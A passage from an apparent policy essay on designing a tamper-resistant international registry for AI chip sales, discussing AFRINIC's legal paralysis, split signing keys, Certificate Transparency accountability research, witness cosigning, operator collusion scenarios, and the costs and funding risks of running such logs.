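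On 8 July 2021, a day after a judge lifted an earlier injunction, AFRINIC announced that it was ending Cloud Innovation's membership. On 13 July, the court ordered it to stop. Ten days later, a judge froze up to $50 million of AFRINIC's money at two banks as security for Cloud Innovation's damages claim. Cloud Innovation's *Litigations and Supreme Court Orders concerning AFRINIC* (2021) presents the orders as confirmation that AFRINIC had acted unlawfully and in bad faith, but MyBroadband reports that the judge froze the money without hearing AFRINIC's side.

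The court at first refused to release the money, but later let AFRINIC use part of it for running costs (Sookun, *AFRINIC regains access to its banks accounts*). On 15 October, AFRINIC's chief executive announced that the court had declared the twelve-week freeze null and void (notice forwarded to network engineers by Tinka, 2021). AFRINIC was not short of money, ending the year with $11.9 million in cash, according to BTW Media's *Freezing a registry's bank accounts*. BTW Media, which often criticizes AFRINIC, blames it for keeping its reserves and its everyday money where one order could freeze both.

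The Internet Governance Project thinks that AFRINIC overreacted and prepared badly for a predictable lawsuit, that Cloud Innovation's lawyers set out to destroy the registry, and that the court should have heard detailed evidence before freezing the accounts. AFRINIC (2022) reported in February that it had also won an appeal over the earlier injunction. But the continuing litigation left it without a working board for several years, as Otieno acknowledges on AFRINIC's behalf in *A hidden layer beneath Africa's digital future*. The members elected a new board only in September 2025, after an election that June was annulled.

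Cloud Innovation has since asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* reports that the court allowed ICANN to take part in the case in May 2026. ICANN argues that the addresses do not belong to AFRINIC, so a liquidator could not distribute them to creditors (Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role* quotes its spokesperson). The founders of a chip registry could avoid part of this dispute by stating in each operator's contract that the operator owns neither the entries nor the right to issue receipts. They would also have to decide who takes over the signing key, because a liquidator normally takes control of everything a company has.

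Cloud Innovation, a company with money at stake, was able to use the courts of Mauritius to paralyse AFRINIC, Africa's IP address registry. Mauritius itself had no evident quarrel with AFRINIC, and it is an unlikely state to worry about when planning against coercion. A chip dealer who loses the right to record sales would have as strong a motive to sue as Cloud Innovation had.

### Immunities and data embassies

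International organisations protect themselves from local courts through headquarters agreements, treaties in which the host state promises to respect an organisation's premises, archives and property. AFRINIC was an ordinary company. Immunity from asset seizure would have prevented the freeze if Mauritian law had recognised that immunity.

But Cloud Innovation had a real contract dispute, and registry members need somewhere to take such disputes. A treaty could give operators immunity from national courts and send complaints to arbitrators, with any damages paid from a separate fund. That immunity may still be incomplete, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that international organisations with ordinary immunity under American law can be sued over commercial activities, as foreign governments can. An operator that charges a fee for each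 log entry might fall under that exception unless the treaty said otherwise.

A headquarters agreement also binds only the states that sign it. The Netherlands has not been accused of breaking its agreement with the International Criminal Court, but the United States could still forbid American companies to serve the court's staff. A chip registry would most need signatures from the countries whose companies supply its software, cloud services and banking, which in practice means the United States and possibly China.

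Estonia uses a similar agreement to protect data abroad. Under a 2017 treaty, it keeps copies of important government databases at its "data embassy" in a state data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the centre without permission, and its courts may not seize the machines. If Russia occupied Estonia, the government could keep using its population and land registers from there.

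A data embassy protects data from the host state and from the loss of the owner's territory, but not from the owner. If a Chinese log operator kept its servers in Luxembourg on these terms, Luxembourg could not read the entries or take the key, but the Chinese government could still give orders to the operator's staff. The arrangement might even leave other members worse off, because Luxembourg's police could not investigate the staff's activities.

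A data embassy would suit archives better. A registry could keep full copies of closed shards in a data embassy that belonged to the registry instead of to one state, and a foreign court could not easily have those copies destroyed. Confidential entries would still need protection from the registry's own employees, whose home countries could coerce them.

### Splitting the signing key

An operator can also arrange matters so that no single state can make it sign. In threshold signing, several holders each have a share of the key, and a fixed number of them must take part to produce a signature. If there are n holders and k must take part, a state needs to control k of them to forge a signature. It needs to control only n − k + 1 to prevent one, because that leaves fewer than k. With five holders:

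| Holders needed to sign | Holders a state must control to forge | Holders a state must control to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Raising the signature threshold makes forgery harder and obstruction easier. For a chip log, requiring three of five holders to sign seems a reasonable compromise if the holders are in five countries that would not act together. If three of them are in allied countries, that alliance can both forge and block. The threshold does not affect disclosure, because reading the entries does not require a signature.

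The best-known split key of this kind protects the DNS. The root servers distribute a signed file, and trust in its signatures depends on one key, the root key. ICANN keeps copies of it in secure devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key in a scripted ceremony, which ICANN streams online. Each site has seven of these volunteers, from many countries, and at least three must take part. Another seven people hold shares of a key that can restore the root key from a backup, and restoring it takes five of those shares.

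This gives less protection against a single government than it seems to, because the volunteers hold only the keys to safe deposit boxes inside the American sites. The smart cards that activate the devices stay in those boxes. If the United States were willing to use force, it could seize the building, drill open the boxes and take the cards along with the devices. A locksmith has already had to drill into a safe at the Californian site, in February 2020, because its lock had failed.

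Two months later, the pandemic kept foreign volunteers from traveling, so some sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video. The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. Everyone agreed to this, and it kept the DNS running. It also showed that a few people in one American building could do the signing if the volunteers gave them the keys.

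At the ceremonies, ICANN uses the root key only to approve a second key for a few months at a time. Verisign, an American company, uses that second key to sign the file each day. Until the approval expired, a government that could compel Verisign could have a false file signed without involving any of the volunteers.

The international volunteers cannot physically prevent abuse, but they would notice an irregular ceremony and could tell the world. Because the root file is public, a false version in wide use would also soon attract attention. The same arrangement would be less useful for a confidential chip log, because fewer people could compare what it signed.

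A chip registry could do better by keeping the key shares themselves in different countries, on machines that local staff control. This would also be faster than a ceremony, since a log signs a new tree head every few seconds or minutes, too often for people to meet each time. Before signing, each machine would have to check that the new tree extends the old one, much as a witness does. A machine that signed whatever the operator sent would protect the key from thieves, but a state that controlled the operator would get the machine's signature automatically.

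The states would also have to decide what a log does when too few machines respond. A backup key that the operator could use alone would keep the log running during an outage, but it would also give the operator's government the power that the split was meant to remove. Without a backup key, a cut cable or an order to switch off three machines would stop the log, and sellers would have to use another operator until the shares were available again.

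## Collusion between operators, sellers and states

An operator colludes when it willingly helps others misuse its log. It shares in the gain, which might be a bribe or, if the operator is close to its government, the chips themselves. It therefore also helps hide the evidence, whereas a coerced operator may stall, object in court or talk to a newspaper. A missing entry looks the same whether someone bribed or threatened the operator.

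Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that an attacker can defeat CT by stealing keys, or coercing signatures, from one certificate authority and any two logs. The attack would also work if all three colluded willingly. In a chip registry that required two receipts, the equivalent collusion would involve a seller and two operators.

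### Diverting 1,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a dealer has a licence to export 1,000 chips to a group of hospitals. It secretly sells them to Firm C, which is in the same country as the hospitals but which the exporting state has banned from buying chips. The importing state doesn't object to Firm C but wants a true record of the chips on its soil, so its customs office demands receipts from two log operators for the sale to the actual buyer. The exporting state reads the logs to see where the chips went. The dealer therefore has to show the importing state a sale to Firm C and the exporting state a sale to the hospitals, and two operators willing to collude can help it do so.

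The two operators could omit the transfer. Both issue receipts for the sale to Firm C, and customs releases the shipment, but neither operator adds the entry to its log. When the exporting state's monitor downloads both logs in full, they still list the dealer as holding 1,000 unsold chips. Both operators have to take part, because an honest one would add the entry and the monitor would find it.

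Or they could split the view, with each operator keeping two trees, one for each state. The importing state sees a sale to Firm C, and the exporting state sees a sale to the hospitals. If the customs office asks for an inclusion proof, it gets a valid one.

| | Omission | Split view |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The dealer, Firm C and both operators | The same, plus someone who can sign for the hospitals if buyers must sign entries |
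| What the operators must do afterwards | Avoid ever answering a request for an inclusion proof | Add all later entries to both trees and always answer from the right one |
| Who could notice in the logs | The customs office, or anyone to whom it passes the receipts | Anyone who sees tree heads from both versions |
| Who could notice on the ground | An inspector at the dealer's warehouse | An inspector at the hospitals |

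A split view would be hard to keep secret if many parties were watching. Even Venafi's brief, accidental split view reached nine monitors. A chip log might have only two or three monitors, and the operators would know who they were.

The dealer could also set up a front company with an approved name, record a sale to it in two honestly run logs and drive the chips to Firm C. This is easier than corrupting operators, which the dealer has reason to do only if someone requires receipts for the real buyer, as the customs office does here.

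### Which plots the evidence exposes

Treitz and Robert Künnemann analysed the CT version of this plot in September 2026 using Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a protocol has a given property or an attack that violates it. In their model the attacker controls the network and can corrupt certificate authorities, logs and monitors, but cannot break signatures or hashes.

Treitz and Künnemann asked whether, once a browser has accepted a false certificate, the evidence can be used to identify everyone who caused this without blaming anyone innocent. They call this property accountability. In their model, the owner of each domain tells the monitor which certificates are genuine.

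The paper compared plain Certificate Transparency with two additions. In receipt auditing, browsers send a monitor some of the certificates and receipts they encounter, and the monitor checks that the logs contain the matching entries. In gossip, browsers send the monitor only the tree heads they have seen, and the monitor checks that these are consistent with what it receives from the log. Chrome has a form of receipt auditing, but no browser uses gossip.

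| System | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify a cheating authority | Can an honest monitor expose a lying log? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | The monitor and the log | No |
| CT with receipt auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| CT with gossip | The monitor and the log | Yes |

Plain CT fails because its monitor looks for false certificates only in the log. In the attack that Tamarin found, a corrupt authority issues a false certificate, a browser accepts it, and a corrupt log hides the entry from the monitor. The monitor therefore reports nothing, and nobody is blamed.

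One honest log among the two that signed the receipts would prevent this, but the attacker chooses both logs. If a browser recognises seven operators and requires two receipts, at least six operators must refuse to collude. Adding an eighth operator without requiring more receipts gives the attacker one more possible accomplice.

The two additions give different results because they give the monitor different signatures. An auditing monitor holds the certificate, which the authority signed, and the receipt, which the log operator signed. If the certificate is false, the authority's signature proves who issued it, and the log operator can no longer hide it. If the entry is missing after the deadline, the receipt proves that the operator failed to add it as promised.

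A gossiping monitor holds a tree head signed only by the log. If no consistency proof connects it to the log's other tree heads, the monitor can correctly blame the log. But a root hash does not show which certificate is missing or whether it was false. A dishonest log could even create suspicion of the certificate authority on its own, by proving to a browser that it contains a legitimate certificate and then showing the monitor a tree without it. The monitor could not tell whether the authority had done anything wrong.

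For the diverted chips, gossip would expose the split view as soon as the two states exchanged tree heads. It would not reveal the omission, because both states would see the same tree with the same entry missing. States that held full copies of the entries could do more than the browsers in the model, by comparing the two trees from the root down and following the hashes that differ to the entry about the 1,000 chips. If sellers had to sign entries, the dealer's signature would be on both versions of the sale.

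Auditing would detect the omission if the customs office asked for an inclusion proof. It would detect the split view only if one state shared its receipts with the other, because the importing state would find its entry in its own version of the tree.

How much auditing is enough depends on how the dealer records the sale. If an auditor checks each false certificate with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, according to Treitz and Künnemann. Suppose the customs office passes a random 2 per cent of entries, with their receipts, to the exporting state:

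```
1 entry for all 1,000 chips:       1 − 0.98        = 2%
20 entries of 50 chips each:       1 − 0.98^20     = 33%
1,000 entries, one for each chip:  1 − 0.98^1000   = more than 99.99%
```

A registry that relied on samples should therefore require a separate entry for each chip. It could probably check every entry instead, since certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day and far fewer AI chips are traded.

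One assumption in the model is that someone has both the knowledge and the motive to complain about a false entry, and this does not hold for chips. A domain's owner knows which certificates it requested and suffers if somebody uses a false one. But only the dealer and Firm C know where the 1,000 chips went, and neither has a motive to complain. Auditing could prove that the operators had left out the sale, but if the logs recorded a sale to a front company, every check would pass until someone went to look for the chips.

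### Who does the auditing

Auditing moves trust from the logs to the monitor that audits them, and the only such monitor for CT belongs to Google. Anyone can monitor the public logs, but an auditor also needs a supply of receipts from users. The receipts reveal which sites users visit, so Chrome sends them only for users who have opted in, and only for a random selection of certificates. Treitz and Künnemann see an inherent tendency towards centralisation in this and call for policy work to counteract it. The concern is more serious because Google also runs logs and keeps Chrome's list of recognised logs.

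An auditor can also receive a false certificate and do nothing, and nobody can then prove whether it ignored the certificate or never received it. Treitz and Künnemann added a rule to their model that requires the monitor to give the browser a signed acknowledgement that it has seen a particular state of the log. With this rule, the evidence identified the guilty parties even when authorities, logs and monitors could all be corrupt. Treitz and Künnemann describe the rule as a demonstration that they have not developed into a practical proposal.

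Chip receipts would be less likely to end up with one auditor, because each customs office would already hold the receipts for its own country's imports and could check them itself. A small state might still hand the work to whichever government supplied its chips, as Mozilla relies on Google's list. That government would then see the small state's entire trade in chips.

### How witnesses countersign

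Gossip and auditing find a deception after someone has relied on it. Syta and colleagues wanted to make it harder for criminals and spy agencies to start one by obtaining a signing key through theft or coercion and using it on a few chosen victims. If a victim's internet provider works for the attacker, the victim may be unable to reach anyone who could expose the fraud. Syta and colleagues therefore propose that the checking party reject any statement not signed by enough independent witnesses. An attacker with the operator's key must then corrupt the witnesses too, or show them the false statement and risk exposure.

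Their system, called CoSi, combines any number of countersignatures into one. It uses a public value G for which anyone can compute G^x from a number x, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x. Each witness i has a private key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. To sign a tree head S, the operator and the witnesses go through four steps:

1. The operator announces a signing round.
2. Each witness picks a secret random number vᵢ and sends back Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. Multiplying these together gives V.
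3. The operator hashes V together with the tree head to get c = H(V, S), and sends c and the tree head to every witness.
4. Each witness checks the tree head and, if it is satisfied, returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ. Adding these up gives r.

The signature is the pair (c, r). A customs office would multiply the witnesses' public keys to get X, compute G^r · X^c, and check that hashing the result with S gives c. This works because the private keys cancel out, which leaves V:

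```
G^r · X^c  =  G^(sum of v − c · sum of x) · G^(c · sum of x)  =  G^(sum of v)  =  V
```

Every new witness must prove that it knows its own private key before joining. Otherwise it could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's key, then produce signatures that seem to include the other witness. In a registry shared by rival states, one state could make a rival's witness appear to have approved tree heads it had never seen.

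In a test with simulated network delays, 8,192 witnesses signed together in about two seconds, but collecting separate signatures became impractical above about 256 witnesses. A chip registry is unlikely to need that many, so it could attach each witness's signature to the tree head, as current witness networks do.

A witness today keeps the last tree head it signed for each log. Suppose it last signed the log of one of the dealer's operators when the log had 6,000 entries, and the log now has 6,400:

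1. The operator sends the witness the new tree head and a consistency proof from 6,000 to 6,400.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature, and checks the proof against the tree head it has stored.
3. If both are correct, the witness stores the new tree head and signs it. If the operator has switched to a different version of the log, it can't produce a valid proof, and the witness refuses.
4. The operator publishes the tree head with the countersignatures it has collected.

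The specification *tlog cosignature* lets those who rely on a log check for a quorum of countersignatures before they trust an inclusion proof. Its companion, *tlog witness*, requires no authentication of requests beyond the operator's signature on the tree head, so an operator does not need an account with each witness.

Countersigning would not have stopped the dealer's omission if customs had looked only at receipts. Syta and colleagues noticed the same gap when they added CoSi to Google's CT log software. Browsers typically checked receipts and never looked at a tree head, so they would not have benefited directly. The customs office would have to demand an inclusion proof against a countersigned tree head. To provide that proof, the operators would have to record the sale to Firm C in the tree that the witnesses had signed.

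To split the view, the operators would also need enough countersignatures for each version. They could get these from honest witnesses by showing one version to half of them and the other to the rest, so the quorum has to be large enough to prevent this. Membership also cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could set up enough false witnesses to meet the quorum. In CoSi, the operator chooses the witnesses. A chip registry could not leave that choice to operators that might be colluding, so each state would have to decide whose countersignatures its customs office accepted.

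### Old tree heads

Operators can sometimes deceive a monitor without a split view. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from an open-source transparency log project, describes an attacker who lets the monitor see only old tree heads while the witnesses sign every new one as usual. The operators in the example could add the sale to Firm C to a countersigned tree while the exporting state's monitor kept receiving last month's version. Because one version is an earlier stage of the other, the two are consistent, so nobody could later prove that the operators or the witnesses had done anything wrong.

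The note proposes putting a timestamp on each tree head and having witnesses check that it is roughly correct. A monitor that has received nothing recent would then know something is wrong. IETF's *updates in witness ecosystem* (2024), slides for a working group of the internet's main standards body, lists formats in which witnesses sign the time along with the tree head. A registry could require a fresh tree head every hour and treat a log as unavailable to any state that did not receive one.

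### Who runs witnesses in 2026

Few witness services were ready for serious use in 2026, and several depended on the same organisations. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines with open-source hardware and software that volunteers look after around the world. Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, so the article treats it as resting on the reputation of one organisation. The same team develops and maintains Google's CT logs. In April 2026, Google listed witnesses for development and testing and was still preparing its production witness.

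Sigsum has a set of witnesses for production use. Its first standard policy recognises two logs and three witnesses (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis run one witness each, and the first two also run the logs. All three have the same parent company, and Rudberg acknowledges this as a weakness. The parent could in principle direct every log and witness in the policy.

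IPng Networks, a small Swiss company that runs CT logs, also runs a testing witness and a staging witness. In late November its production witness was under construction and had no launch date. The company tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, far more than a chip registry would need. A state with a modest budget could therefore run a witness for every operator in the registry. But IPng's witnesses use OmniWitness, which Google's team developed, so a fault in that program could affect witnesses in several countries.

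### What a confidential log leaves to check

A witness handles only hashes and signatures, so it could countersign a chip log without learning who owns any chips. The article on ArmoredWitness gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses can confirm that nobody has altered the list but not that the firmware on it is legitimate. Similarly, fifty witnesses could countersign a chip log without detecting that the dealer had sold every chip to a front company.

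Only someone who can read the entries can find that sale, and companies resist giving outsiders this access. In *SoK*, a survey of transparency systems that use logs, Hicks (2023) observes that companies are extremely reluctant to disclose anything they can call commercially confidential. If a system's designers remove sensitive details before an entry goes into the log, even a trusted auditor never sees them. If they remove the details only when they release data, the log holds the full entries and different readers can have different levels of access.

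Early removal would suit the chip companies but could ruin the registry. An entry such as "between 500 and 2,000 chips, South-East Asia" would be true of both the hospitals and Firm C. Late removal keeps the evidence, but it also gives each operator a full record that it could hand to its government. Late removal seems better if the main worry is diversion. A state more worried about revealing its military's chips would probably prefer early removal.

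Late removal would also leave few monitors. Outsiders such as Ayer found some of CT's worst faults because the logs were public. A confidential registry would depend on inspectors approved by the member states, and a state might let foreign inspectors read only the entries for chips from the inspectors' own country. Such an inspector could check that those entries were in the tree but would not notice if an entry they could not read listed the same chips under another holder's name.

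The analysis by Treitz and Künnemann makes this harder. States could exchange tree heads freely, since these reveal little beyond the size of the log, but tree heads alone do not identify a cheating seller. Receipt auditing can, but the auditor has to see the entry. A registry could limit this disclosure by letting only the two states involved in a sale audit it.

Publishing more of the log would not replace inspectors. Hicks cites Ferry and Eckersley, who found that accountability in English local authorities weakened when a duty to publish data replaced formal audits. The datasets had little context, and the public lacked the time and resources to analyse them. A public list of hashes would give outsiders even less to work with.

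### If a chip maker runs a log

A chip maker with its own log would need only one other operator's help to hide a sale, because it could sign one of the two required receipts itself, much as DigiCert and Sectigo sign receipts for certificates they issue. If two chip makers ran logs, each could sign receipts for sales the other wanted to hide, and together they would satisfy the registry's two-operator rule without any outsider.

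A chip maker would have some reason to hide sales, since it earns money even from chips that go to buyers its government would have refused. If it operated a log, it could see which customers were buying from its competitors, and how much. It could also benefit from delaying entries for resales, since second-hand chips compete with new ones.

Unlike other log operators, a chip maker has the list of genuine chip identifiers and, if each chip contains a private key, can tell which public keys are real. It could therefore reject an entry for chips that never existed, which an outside operator might accept. It also has a reason to keep counterfeits out.

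A registry could get most of this benefit without relying on a log run by the maker. The maker could sign a list of the chips it had produced, and every operator could check new entries against that list. If makers ran logs anyway, the rules could require two receipts from operators with no stake in the sale and treat the maker's receipt as an extra. An issuer that runs logs can still be caught, as Symantec was in CT. Treitz and Künnemann cite the discovery of false Symantec certificates in CT logs as a success for the system, but those logs were open to anyone.

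### Rivals as auditors

A rival state has good reasons to check an operator carefully. It wants to find missing entries, it can pay for skilled staff, and it gains nothing by protecting the operator's reputation. Rival monitors would also make auditors less likely to do nothing, because an American auditor would have to assume that a Chinese one might report whatever the American one ignored.

This works only against deceptions that hurt the rival. If Firm C were buying the 1,000 chips for China, the Chinese auditor would have good reason to stay silent. A state that discovered a diversion might also withhold the evidence, either to use it in a later negotiation or to protect a spy who had supplied part of it.

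The more common objection is that a state could falsely accuse a rival's operator to have it removed or to justify leaving the agreement. The cryptography helps a great deal against this. Hicks reports a proof by Chase and Meiklejohn that nobody can frame an honest CT log for misbehaviour. If an accuser claims that a log split its view, other members can ask for the contradictory tree heads instead of judging the accuser's motives.

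The proof does not protect an operator from someone who misreads the evidence, whether carelessly or dishonestly. Treitz and Künnemann note that an attacker on the network could replay an old message from an honest log, making a recent entry appear to be missing. To rule this out, they had to assume a secure channel between the monitor and the log. A chip registry should let an accused operator answer with an inclusion proof, which would resolve the dispute if the entry had been in the log all along.

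Many accusations would not involve signatures. A state might claim that an operator had refused its companies' entries, that a buyer was a front for an army, or that 1,000 chips were not in the building listed in the log. A rival's claim would be weak evidence, and only test entries or an inspection by people from more than one country could settle the dispute. CT's record is no guide to how often a hostile government would make such claims, because the outsiders who found CT's faults were mostly engineers who wanted it to work.

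Rival witnesses could also obstruct the log by refusing to countersign. In CoSi, the operator can proceed without them, and the signature lists which witnesses are missing, so each customs office can decide whether the rest are enough. The registry's rules could also require any witness that refuses to countersign to publish the two tree heads it claims are inconsistent. An honest operator could then publish the consistency proof between them, which anyone could check in less than a second.

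## Loss of funding and operators that leave

An honest operator that no state has coerced may still close its log because its funder runs out of money or loses interest.

### Who pays for CT logs

Certificate authorities run most of the CT logs, as McPherrin notes in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). These authorities have a commercial reason to pay for logs, because Chrome rejects new certificates that lack receipts, and an authority that cannot get receipts cannot sell usable certificates. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, finds this dependence "terrifying", because a shortage of working logs would stop authorities from issuing certificates. Let's Encrypt (2019) wrote that running a log "helps us take control of our destiny" when it opened its first log, Oak.

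Sectigo, a competing certificate authority that runs its own logs, initially paid for Let's Encrypt's Oak log. Sectigo said that few logs could handle large volumes, and that authorities might be unable to log their certificates if one or two of those logs failed. The sponsorship was for one year, according to The Register's *We like transparency and we're a CA, hackers hack all night* (2019). Oak accepted entries until December 2025, so Let's Encrypt evidently found other funding.

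That money comes from donors. Let's Encrypt belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), whose *Annual Reports* describe it as "100% funded by charitable contributions" from people and organisations. Governments contribute too. ISRG recently announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers. Geomys runs its log for free and earns its income from maintenance contracts with five technology companies.

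A chip maker would have a motive like Sectigo's to pay for a log as long as customs officers held back shipments without receipts. If the officers stopped doing so, chip makers would lose that motive, as Venafi did once it saw no further need for its log. Donors seem unlikely to fund a confidential registry, since few charities would pay for records that the public cannot read.

### What a log costs to run

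Let's Encrypt's old logs were expensive to run. In March 2024, its *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* named the database behind its Oak log as the biggest challenge. Let's Encrypt kept splitting the data into more databases, and each one added work and cost. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put the yearly cloud bill at "approaching seven figures". A six-month shard took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and people trying to download whole logs repeatedly overloaded the databases.

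MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* argues that such a log need not cost this much. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes would cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's published price, and that the whole database should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000, even with powerful machines and several copies. MerkleMap was explaining its refusal to support the new type of log, so it had a reason to make the old type look cheap. But the two sides differ little on the price of storage. Aas attributes the high cost to the database, which needed large machines with fast disks and a lot of memory to serve its readers.

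Static logs don't need that database. Geomys's roughly $10,000 a year covers hardware, data centre space and bandwidth. Valsorda reports that in June 2026 the log took up 314 gibibytes and sent out 400 to 800 megabits a second. He considers four processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory sufficient. McPherrin wrote that Let's Encrypt's static logs might cost more than Geomys's, but still far less than Oak.

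Let's Encrypt has since made the change. By December 2025, its Oak logs had stopped taking entries and other authorities were already using the new logs (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*).

Geomys's figure leaves out wages. Valsorda thinks one person working office hours can probably keep a log within the browsers' uptime rule. If a log is down, certificate authorities use another. A chip registry could tolerate short outages as easily only if buyers in every country had a second operator willing to take their entries.

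### How large a chip registry would be

*AI Chip Sales*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many AI chips the main designers ship each quarter. Its figures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 6 million chips for the first nine months of 2024, or roughly 8 million a year. These totals are rough, because the top of the range for most of the estimates is about twice the bottom, and they leave out smaller makers.

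The number of chips has grown much more slowly than their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Most of the growth in the computing power of Google's chips, called TPUs, has come from better chips. In the third quarter of 2024, Google received about 559,000 TPUs, equal in computing power to 183,000 Nvidia H100s. Two years later, its supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in a quarter, equal to 2 million H100s, so the number of chips had risen by 43 per cent and their computing power about elevenfold.

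If all AI chips had followed the TPUs, makers would ship about 11 million in 2026. If chips had not improved at all, the growth in computing power would imply 50 million. A guess of 20 million leaves some room for error. Suppose each new chip changes hands three times on its way to a data centre, and the registry also carries 40 million older chips into the year's new shard:

```
20 million new chips × 3 transfers     =   60 million entries
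40 million older chips × 1 entry each  =   40 million entries
total                                  =  100 million entries a year
```

Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates on some days (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*). Ten such days would equal the chip registry's yearly total. Ristić reports that many CT logs each hold more than two billion certificates, more than twenty times that total.

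In 2019 Let's Encrypt planned for one terabyte of database storage per 100 million certificate entries. Chip entries may be larger or smaller, but at that rate a year of registry entries would fit in one terabyte. Storing a terabyte costs about $1,400 a year at the Amazon price that MerkleMap quotes, so five operators could each keep a full copy for about $7,000 a year in total.

Location checks could make a log more expensive to run. If every one of 60 million chips reported its location daily and the operator logged each report, the registry would gain about 22 billion entries a year. That is three times the seven billion certificates that Let's Encrypt issued in its first ten years (ISRG 2025 annual report). Storing them would cost about $300,000 a year for each copy, and the cost would grow with every year of reports kept. An operator could avoid nearly all of this cost by logging a location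 only when it changes.

### Where the rest of the money would go

Even a small catalogue can be expensive to keep. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw in computer products its own number, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. A chip registry would probably add more entries than that every day. But the American government's contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025). The contract seems to have covered a related catalogue as well, but storage can account for only a tiny part of that sum.

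A chip log would need more staff than a CT log. McPherrin points out that CT operators need no formal audit, because anyone can check a log by observing it. If the entries were confidential, the registry would have to pay auditors to check them, and each operator would need people to guard them. Each operator would also need lawyers, as AFRINIC did when a customer had AFRINIC's accounts frozen.

An invented budget for one operator gives an idea of the proportions:

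| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, hosting and bandwidth | Ten times what Geomys pays | $0.1 million |
| Engineers and security staff | Eight people at $200,000 each | $1.6 million |
| Outside audits | – | $0.3 million |
| Legal defence and insurance | – | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $2.5 million |

Hardware is 4 per cent of the total. Five such operators would cost $12.5 million a year. Inspecting 500 data centres a year at $50,000 a visit would add $25 million, and a small secretariat could bring the registry's total cost to $40 million a year. The inspection cost is the least certain of these figures and could be far higher. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, and inspections and related checks take the largest share.

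### When a government stops paying

In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE's vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned that funding for CVE would expire the next day and that the government seemed to have no plan to renew it. MITRE said that it would then add no new records and that the website would eventually close, though the old records would stay available on the code-sharing site GitHub. That evening the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, used an option in the contract to extend it by eleven months, to 16 March 2026.

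Several members of CVE's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation and said they had spent a year planning to move the programme there, because they objected to tying a worldwide resource to a single government sponsor. The Stack reports that Luxembourg's computer emergency centre also launched a decentralised scheme. But the Foundation had yet to publish its structure, so it could hardly have taken over the next morning. If the Foundation and the Luxembourg scheme had both started issuing numbers, the same flaw might have received two different numbers. In a chip registry, rival emergency replacements could list the same chip under two holders.

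The US government kept funding the CVE programme. Its board learned on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a report reproduced on longform.social (2026). ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* says that even the board could not see the terms of the new contract. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. A law would make it harder for an official to let the programme lapse unnoticed, but it would also tie CVE more closely to the US government. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, identified the world's dependence on a single registry as the main danger.

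Having many governments pay only partly reduces this dependence. The United States owes 22 per cent of the United Nations' regular budget under the scale for 2025 to 2027, and China owes about 20 per cent. Secretary-General António Guterres told members in January 2026 that unpaid dues had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years of dues, so a large state can leave the organisation short of money for a long time before it faces this penalty.

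The IAEA has a similar two-year rule. The United States is responsible for about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and for decades has paid UN bodies late in the year, although payment is due in January. An inspectorate that relies on each year's dues may have to postpone hiring or inspections for months, even if the money eventually arrives.

Governments can also leave. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The IAEA was not among them, and a state might value a chip registry for the same reasons it values nuclear inspections. But the order shows that one government can stop supporting dozens of organisations at once, so a registry's designers should not assume that operators funded by the same government would lose that funding one at a time.

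### Four ways to pay

The invented budget of $40 million makes it possible to compare the main options:

| Source of money | What the payers would owe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions (dues set by a formula) | On the UN's scale, the United States $8.8 million and China $8 million a year | A large state can pay late or stop |
| Fee on new chips | $2 on each of 20 million chips | Income falls when sales fall |
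| Endowment | $1 billion at the start, if the registry can spend 4 per cent a year | The founders must find the money at once |
| Payment by host states | $2.5 million a year for each operator, with inspections paid for separately | The host gains a second hold over its operator |

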